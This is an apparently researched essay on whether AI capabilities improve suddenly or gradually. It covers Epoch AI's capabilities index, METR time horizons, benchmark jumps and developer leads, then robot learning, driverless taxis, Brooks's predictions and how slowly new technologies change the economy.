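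All these estimates are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is nearly useless here. At 6 points a year, a single release would have had to raise the record by 60 points to meet it, and the whole industry raised it by only about 47 in the almost four years between GPT-4 and late 2026.

The faster progress after the initial jump mattered more than the jump itself. On the day o1-mini came out, the line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. By June 2026, the old line would have put the record at about 144, while the new line had reached 162. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that 18-point difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

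Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this pattern against seven others, including a single straight line and several kinds of accelerating curve. It fitted each to the early data and checked how well it predicted later models. On three of four measures, a pair of lines predicted best, with a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for exactly how it did.

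The exception was WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

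Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimates that progress became 90% faster. The date may be earlier than those models because the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the points after a jump.

Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the record rose in 13 steps, with an effective number of about 8. Two models released three months apart, o1-mini and the full o1, together accounted for 39% of the gain over those two years. Progress since 2024 has therefore been less even than a smooth line suggests, but no single model accounts for most of it.

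### The records of 2026

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the pace since September 2024 is 14 points a year, and an earlier one was 15. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That is 16 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier, or about 15 points a year. The line fitted to records up to June predicts 165.3 for Astra's release date, so Astra was within about a month of the trend.

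Over shorter periods the record rose less regularly. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model beat it over the summer. By the end of August the record was about two months behind the line. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scored 164, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

The autumn is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares an older model with the rest, puts the best score at 173. The trend line gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so 173 is high but within the range. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November. Claude Opus 4.5 now scores 152 instead of 150, while Gemini 3 Pro still scores 153. If Astra's score did not change, the record has risen by 7 points in three months or less, which would be about as large as the step of September 2024. If the new method added two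 points to Astra's score, the real rise was only 5 points.

Other signs suggest that progress may be speeding up again. According to Globaia, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months. But this is a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was more cautious about an earlier run of strong results, noting that the improvement on long tasks was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that developers could not sustain.

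### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance that a system completes a task which takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a person would need, and the system may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

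METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) one of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) one of 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024, the month after the first reasoning models came out.

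When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures rely heavily on the kinds of technical problem that developers train their models to solve, so they aren't independent measurements of general ability.

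The time horizon stopped being useful for detecting jumps in the spring of 2026. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the curve's β is 1, a system with a 20-hour horizon completes 71% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon completes 88%. On ten such tasks, the first would be expected to succeed about seven times and the second about nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. A new model could therefore have three times the horizon of the last one without METR being able to tell.

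### Scores that leapt

While the index rose steadily, scores on some individual tests jumped. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Astra wrote a compact algebraic notation for the games and built its own tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling the result a significant step change.

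The S-shaped curve could explain part of this leap, but only if it is unusually steep for this test. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 in March, has an index score of 155, and Astra has 166. If the steepness, *a*, is 0.2, an 11-point gain would raise a test score from 0.5% to only about 4%. To reach 62.7%, *a* would have to be about 0.5. The curve may be that steep, because a player can finish a game after understanding it but gets almost nowhere before then. Or models may have improved faster at learning new games than at most other things. With only three scores in six months, either explanation is possible, but the second would still mean a leap in one ability over two or three releases.

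Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose almost as fast, but in more steps. On the corrected version of the test, GPT-5 Pro scored 20% in October 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 32% two months later, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and 88% for Claude Fable 5 (June). OpenAI reports 98% for Astra, and the best score is now 100%. The test went from mostly unsolved to fully solved in about a year, but the scores in between gave several warnings. Scores for Anthropic's models rose more abruptly, from 5% in November 2025 to 88% the following June, largely because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI.

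Once scores are close to 100%, a test can no longer show how much better the next model is. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that fits simple curves to Epoch AI's data, gives an example for Tier 4. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The essay warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the principle is sound. An error of 4 points is more than three months of progress at the recent rate, so a jump of that size could go unnoticed. Tests that nearly every model fails can also hide improvement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a board-game test of whether models learn from experience, and models mostly struggle with it. They could become a good deal better at learning from experience before their scores rise much.

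Cyber security offers some evidence of sudden change outside test scores. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that two models had exceeded its earlier trends on cyber tasks. Telling whether that was a single jump or the start of a faster trend will require results from later models. *The Epoch Brief* reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The way a test is scaled can't explain discoveries of real flaws, though more people were also using AI to look for them.

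Astra leapt ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but improved less on some other tests. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the company's previous model. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that topped the index. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi found Anthropic's record-setting model not appreciably better for everyday purposes than the company's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, though he thought the difference would show on long and difficult tasks.

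### When the test changes and the model doesn't

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that presents each task, stores what the model has done so far and passes on its answers. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% in one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The change of harness added 37 percentage points, more than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to Astra. Both results are real, and the higher one may be the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer, who gets the memory features too. But comparing 99.9% with an older model's score in the standard harness makes the improvement between models look much larger than it was.

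Changes to a composite index can also hide progress. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its Intelligence Index. Eight days later it listed the same model at 53 because it had revised the index. By November the record was 65, held by Claude Fable 5.2. If the scale did not change again, this was a gain of 12 points, but comparing only the first and last scores would suggest a slight decline.

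Safety measures have also interfered with testing. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top with these substitute answers, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules on retaining data would have exposed the private questions. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has no verified score from Fable 5's launch in June, and some of the rise to 30.2% in July may have happened earlier.

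The timing of releases also affects how sudden progress looks. If a company improves its models by 14 points a year, releasing one every three months gives steps of 3.5 points, and releasing one a year gives a single step of 14. AI Impacts' method allows for this, but users would still experience the yearly release as a sudden change. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked that its conclusions held when it filled in the days between releases. Estimates also depend on whether they include unreleased models. METR's estimate of the recent trend at Anthropic was higher than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer models that the public had not seen.

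### How far ahead anyone got

Epoch AI's table makes it possible to work out how long each record lasted before another developer matched it:

| Record model | Index score | First model from another developer to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days |
| o1-mini (OpenAI), September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 days |
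| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 days |
| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days |

GPT-4 is the strongest example of one developer getting far ahead. Two months after its release, Google's best model in the table, PaLM 2, scored only 114.7. At 6 points a year, GPT-4's lead equals nearly two years of progress, though the two models' wide intervals overlap. GPT-4 may also have been a larger jump than o1-mini, but the trend line begins with GPT-4, so the table has no earlier trend to compare it with. Still, a rival matched it within a year. Catching up was faster than advancing the frontier,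 presumably because other developers by then knew that such a model was possible and roughly how to build one.

The reasoning models are a better test of Yudkowsky's view, since they came from a new way of training and working rather than just a larger model. OpenAI's lead lasted about four months. o3 nominally led for longer, 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days, well inside the margin of error.

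The model that ended o1-mini's lead was also open, meaning DeepSeek published its weights for anyone to download. Open models have since stayed fairly close to closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 reached its score 34 days after a closed model first did. The lag was 204 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, and 133 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

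No model leads in everything, either. Lee gives Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test, 69.9% to 61.2%, but trailed it on business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%.

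These comparisons cover only released models, so a developer that keeps its best system for internal use could be further ahead than they indicate. A four-month lead is also a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is nearly 5 points on the index, or about one doubling of the time horizon.

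## Whether robots will improve suddenly

The tests in the last section all take place on a computer. A human-level robot would also have to grasp, carry and fold things in ordinary rooms, which machines have been slower to learn. In *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) describes robots as developing more gradually than chatbots. This may only be because physical skills are difficult. Slow progress can still be followed by sudden improvement, and a company that teaches one robot a skill can copy it to all the others.

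### Why physical skill is a separate case

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with picking out each cat in a photograph, at which software did not match people until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has worked on the senses and movement for a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so reasoning seems hard to us only because we are new to it.

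The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox by comparing how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox is bound to look true. Narayanan also thinks it gives people false comfort that robots won't improve suddenly. Recognising objects was a standard example of what computers could not do until around 2012, when deep learning improved it dramatically with ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

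One reader replied on AI as Normal Technology that 32 bytes can describe a chess position, while billions of billions of bytes would not fully describe a flower. The reader expected slow progress in robotics, with some leaps along the way. The complexity of physical objects is a better reason than evolution to think robotics is hard, although a robot needs to know very little about a flower to pick it up. But the paradox is about how hard problems are, and Narayanan's example suggests that a hard problem can be solved quickly. Even then, AlexNet's lead in 2012 equaled only a few years of earlier progress.

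Robots also lack a record of movement and touch comparable to the text that people had already written when developers began training language models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, or about 11 years without a break. The research models that Wang's group tracked learned from up to 300 billion tokens of text, and commercial models use far more. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 1,700 years to read 300 billion tokens. There is plenty of video of people using their hands, but it doesn't record how hard they press.

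Robots also need better batteries and hands, which software can't provide. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. In a January 2026 review of the field, he wrote that humanoid robots run for only minutes on a battery, grasp things very slowly and need people to pick them up when they fall. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

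Mistakes are also more serious for robots. A language model can get millions of answers wrong in training without hurting anyone, while a robot practises in real time and may break things. In 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, the leading American service at the time, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise's owner, General Motors, suspended the service, then closed it in December 2024.

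### From camera images to movement

Many general-purpose robots now use vision-language-action models. Developers build these by taking a network that has already learned from images and text and training it to control motors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion parameters, most of them in a vision and language network from Google.

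If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, a planning model turns the request into a first step, such as opening the fridge door. Another model can generate a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, including details the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle. The main model receives the instruction, the picture, up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network uses this information to produce the next 50 motor commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and by then the model has produced new commands based on newer images.

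The commands start as random numbers. *π0.5* (2025), a paper on an earlier model from the same company, explains the method. In training, the model receives a mixture x of a command a from a demonstration and random noise ω:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The number τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the real command, and the model learns to predict ω − a. If the real command a is 0.6, the noise ω is −0.2 and τ is 0.5, then x is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −0.8. Subtracting half of that from x gives 0.6 again. To control a robot, π0.7 starts with pure noise and removes the predicted difference in five steps. This lets it choose one of several good movements. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would hit the cup.

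Most demonstrations come from people who operate the robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence also used videos of people, material from the web and recordings of its robots' own attempts, including failures. People labelled mistakes and gave each recording a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot works, the system specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes, so the model can learn from bad attempts without copying them. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by training on the best 30% of recordings, the best 50%, the best 80% and then all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings if the model was trained with the labels, but could decline if it wasn't.

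Practice can improve a robot beyond what it learns from demonstrations. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method for doing this with reinforcement learning. The company first made specialist models for jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso, then included recordings of their practice in the training of its general model, π0.7. The general model roughly matched the specialists and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Some developers also let robots practise in simulators, which is much faster than practising in a real room. They build a virtual copy of the robot and train it under simulated physics, as Sexton describes.

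### Results in unfamiliar places

Many impressive robot videos show a machine in the room where it learned its task. Physical Intelligence tested its *π0.5* model on robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and other things in a drawer. Many of the tasks lasted two to five minutes, and the researchers gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes scored about 50%. Physical Intelligence reported consistent success over ten trials of each task, but also called the model "far from perfect".

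Ten trials can show that a robot has a skill, but not that it is reliable. Even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would require about 3,000 successes in a row. At three and a half minutes each, that takes 175 hours, and a new version of the model might need the whole test again.

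A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's two previous models. They also asked for the opposite of what the robots usually did, such as putting dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin. The older models tended to do the usual task anyway, while π0.7 usually followed the instructions.

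In the most striking test, π0.7 folded a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. All the folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones, and the new arms had to grip the cloth from a different angle. The researchers compared π0.7 with ten operators who averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. The operators were working through the same clumsy grippers, so this doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. The paper's speed comparisons are with other robots, not people.

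Ai and colleagues put success at over 90% for many familiar tasks, and at 60–80% for new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot. They admit that it is hard to tell what counts as new, because such a large collection of data may contain something similar. The chance of a failure also grows over a long job, as it does for language models. If a robot succeeds at each task 90% of the time and failures are independent, it would complete ten tasks in a row only 35% of the time.

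In its announcement *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims a "step-change in generalization", but its comparisons with older models suggest several smaller steps. When the researchers moved skills from large arms to a smaller robot, π0.5 did very badly, π0.6 did quite well and π0.7 did well too. In the harder case of putting a shirt in a bag with a single large arm, π0.7 did far better than both older models. Each model could handle slightly harder transfers than the one before, though someone who tested only the shirt task would see a jump.

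The new ability also had several causes. Other researchers had already used memory, planning and pictures of goals, and π0.7 combined them with better-labelled data. Leaving out either the labels or the recordings of the robots' own attempts made the model noticeably worse. This looks more like the accumulation of modest improvements that Hanson describes than one large insight.

People can teach π0.7 new jobs by voice, which could make later progress faster. A person talks the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, one step at a time. After researchers trained a planner on those spoken instructions, the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with a person guiding it. Earlier models followed instructions too poorly for this to work. Teaching by voice needs no new recordings of arm movements, so a person without a remote-control rig could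 add skills.

### What more data buys

Experiments on training data mostly show steady gains. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained robot models on different amounts of video filmed from a person's point of view, then tested them on simulated two-armed tasks. Each tenfold increase in the hours of video raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *IronMind* (2026) found a similar pattern in the prediction error of a humanoid robot's model. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested the effect of human video on real robots, using three tasks with 20 trials each.

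| Experiment | Increase in training data | Measure | Least data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 hours | Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| *IronMind* | 250 to 10,000 hours | Error in how wide the hand opens | 20.0 mm | 15.7 mm |
| *LAPT-Scale*, its own method | 1,000 to 5,000 hours | Success with real robots | 63.3% | 85.0% |

Other studies found similar results. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose steadily on three types of robot as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

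These lines rise smoothly but slowly. In *Open-HumanWAM*, the last tenfold increase in video raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 10.8 points. If each further tenfold increase added as much, reaching 95% would take about 5 million hours of video. On a harder test that varied the conditions at random, the best score was 42.9%, and reaching 95% would take billions of hours. These extrapolations aren't literal forecasts, since better methods would change the line, but they show why more of the same data may not be enough.

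More variety helps more than more repetition. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how far a robot's score fell short of perfect as researchers added training environments. The shortfall Y followed a power law:

Y = βX^α

Here X is the number of environments and α is negative. If α were −0.5, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall. Using more varied objects had a similar effect. But when the environments and objects stayed the same, extra demonstrations improved performance quickly at first and then hardly at all.

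Physical Intelligence also found that more varied training data improved performance. For π0.5, the researchers used data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations while keeping the number of training examples the same. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well in the test homes as one trained on data from those homes. For π0.7, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data reduced performance much more than removing a random fifth.

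Precision seems to need something other than more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that coping with new places and making exact movements are largely separate abilities, so a model can cope well with new places and still be clumsy. In *IronMind*, forty times as much data reduced the error in hand opening by only 22%. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take roughly 37,000 times as much data. A home robot might therefore learn to find the right shelf in any kitchen long before it could thread a needle.

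Performance on single skills is also less steady than the averages. *LAPT-Scale* compared its own method with a rival that used labels of hand movements. The rival's success rate on a cup task was 50% after 1,000 hours of video, 100% after 3,000 and 40% after 5,000. With 20 trials, chance could explain a change of 20 points but is unlikely to explain one of 60. Something in the training had improved the skill and then damaged it. Some variation also comes from the testing itself. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) set out to measure how often the same model gets a different result from the same starting position, and how often a person's scores differ from what the recording shows. Few studies of real robots report either figure.

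Human video may be the best candidate for a sudden gain. *UniWAM* (2026) combined it with robot data in amounts from 250 to 5,000 hours. With small amounts, the differences between human hands and robot arms seemed to hinder the model, but with more data it began to transfer what it had learned from one to the other. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence also described this transfer as emerging when models grow. If a model reaches the point where the transfer works, a huge store of existing video becomes useful to it without any new recordings of robot movement.

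*Open-HumanWAM* gives some reason to doubt that the threshold would produce a jump in performance. Success in its simulated scenes rose gradually across the whole range of video hours, including the last step from 5,000 to 50,000. Brooks argues, more fundamentally, that companies are collecting the wrong data for dexterity and trying to learn the wrong thing from it, and he is confident that this will remain so for at least ten years. Recent results showing that human video helps robots cope with new scenes are some evidence against his view, but much weaker evidence about fine hand control, which is what he was writing about.

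General skill may add little to a factory robot that does one job all day. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* describes a comparison in which a model trained from scratch did at least as well as one with broad earlier training when there were plenty of demonstrations of the task. General skill matters most in homes and small workshops, where nobody will record hundreds of demonstrations of every chore.

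### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars are the best-documented example of how long it takes to go from a demonstration to a service. Brooks attended a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. Twenty years later, a driverless car race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, persuaded many people that the idea was practical. In 2012 Brooks rode on a highway in a forerunner of the cars now operated by Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its San Francisco licence now allows about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny share of the cars there.

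The delay was mostly due to rare events. A car can learn to handle ordinary traffic fairly easily, but over its lifetime it will also meet floods, erratic drivers and broken signals. Sexton calls these fat tails, a term from statistics for unusual events that are common enough to matter. Proving that a car can handle them takes a long time. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At 50,000 miles per car each year, that would take 100 cars 60 years, but 4,000 cars only 18 months. Safety evidence therefore builds up very slowly while the fleet is small, then much faster as it grows.

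Waymo also opened before it had solved every problem. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks counts this help as a reason to doubt that the cars are really driverless. Such help also lets a capability with a high threshold spread gradually. If each request takes five minutes, one person can look after 12 machines that each need help once an hour, or 120 that each need it once every ten hours. A service can therefore start while its machines still need frequent help, and become cheaper as the software improves.

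That arrangement depends on the machines not all needing help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. Requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Three days after the power cut, the company said it was sending every car an update to deal with the problem.

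Judging other robots by self-driving cars may be too pessimistic. Sexton points out that a humanoid robot weighs far less than a car and moves at walking pace, so most of its mistakes should do less damage. But a household robot has to touch things all day, which a car mainly has to avoid doing. Brooks adds that robots light enough to be safe when they fall can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed.

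### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions with dates and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most predict that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. The table lists several about robots, with his own account of their status in 2026.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | State in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo on course for ten |
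| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that takes a parcel from a van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In a laboratory not before 2026, on sale not before 2030 | No laboratory demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Undecided |

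Brooks has already marked the first three predictions as correct. His prediction about taxis also seems likely to hold. If Waymo kept doubling its number of cities every year, it would have 40 in 2028 and pass 50 only in 2029. He concludes that, if anything, he was a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks's record is good evidence that companies' promises about robots were too optimistic, but weaker evidence about how suddenly robots will improve. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is correct whether it happens in 2029 or never, and whether it comes gradually or all at once. Brooks also judges his own predictions, and sometimes has to decide what still counts. He relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars with remote helpers. His definition of a home robot requires it to cope with stairs, clutter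 and narrow gaps, so the wheeled robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms for *π0.5* don't meet it, but they are closer than his "no laboratory demonstration" suggests.

He predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed, but he had no idea that it would be language models. If a comparable idea for robots has already been published, his method of estimating how long technologies usually take would not identify it. He also did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket.

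In 2025 he added predictions for the following decade. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly in the meantime. He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. The prediction about safety is easier to check than the one about dexterity, because a robot could become very useful while its hands were still much worse than a person's.

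### One skill, many machines

The case for a sudden change is that robots' skills can be copied. Each human apprentice takes years to learn a trade, but once one robot can fold a shirt, its owner can send the same model to every compatible robot overnight, much as Waymo updated its whole fleet after the power cut. The shirt-folding result suggests that the robots don't have to be the same type. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering trial versions of its latest models over the internet for customers to run on their own machines.

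The argument for gradual change is that robots have to be manufactured. Suppose there are 100,000 capable robots and the number doubles every year. Reaching 100 million would take about ten years, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. In the tenth year alone, factories would have to build 51 million robots, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year. Production of motors, gears, sensors and batteries would have to keep pace.

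Doubling every year for a decade would also be exceptional. Brooks calculates that the total number of Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for any complex technology. The table compares the two rates.

| Years from the start | Robots, doubling every year | Robots, growing 38% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 500,000 |
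| 10 | 102 million | 2.5 million |

At the slower rate, the fleet would take more than 21 years to reach 100 million. Brooks says the head of one humanoid robot company expects to have robots in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million machines. To reach that, even a company that started 2026 with 100,000 robots in homes would have to double the number every eight or nine months, about three times as fast as Falcon 9's launches doubled.

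The effect of copying an update to every robot can also be measured in years of fleet growth. If the update doubles the useful work each robot does, total robot work doubles overnight, a gain that a fleet doubling every year would achieve in 12 months. A tenfold improvement equals 3.3 years of such growth, or about seven years if the fleet grows by 38% a year. The people who do that work now would certainly notice either improvement, but neither would count as even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard.

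If the robots were nearly useless before the update, total robot work could rise a hundredfold in a week. But few people buy useless robots, so the fleet would probably be small when the breakthrough came. Owners would also have to test the new skill and satisfy safety regulators before leaving the machines alone with customers. A sudden change across the economy requires machines that are already in place, bought for some other purpose.

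Some robots already in use could take on new work with better software, but many lack the hardware. Sexton reported in 2025 that Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses, and a company that Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots for homes. But many of Amazon's robots are flat, wheeled machines that move shelves, and a software update can't add an arm to a robot vacuum cleaner. Industrial arms are better suited to new tasks. The pair that folded shirts with π0.7 had simple two-jawed grippers, and nobody had collected any folding data with them. Owners of similar arms might need to add only cameras, a new gripper and a network connection to put them to new work. That would take months, while building a fleet from nothing would take years.

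## How quickly disruption follows capability

A jump in what machines can do may take years to change output and jobs. If an overnight software update enabled every industrial arm to fold shirts, a laundry with such an arm would still have to work out how shirts reach it, who checks the results and what the staff do instead. Conversely, a technology can spread gradually for decades and then change an industry within a few years, as electricity did in American factories.

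### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David (1990) replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos. Engineers already expected electricity to transform factories, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50%.

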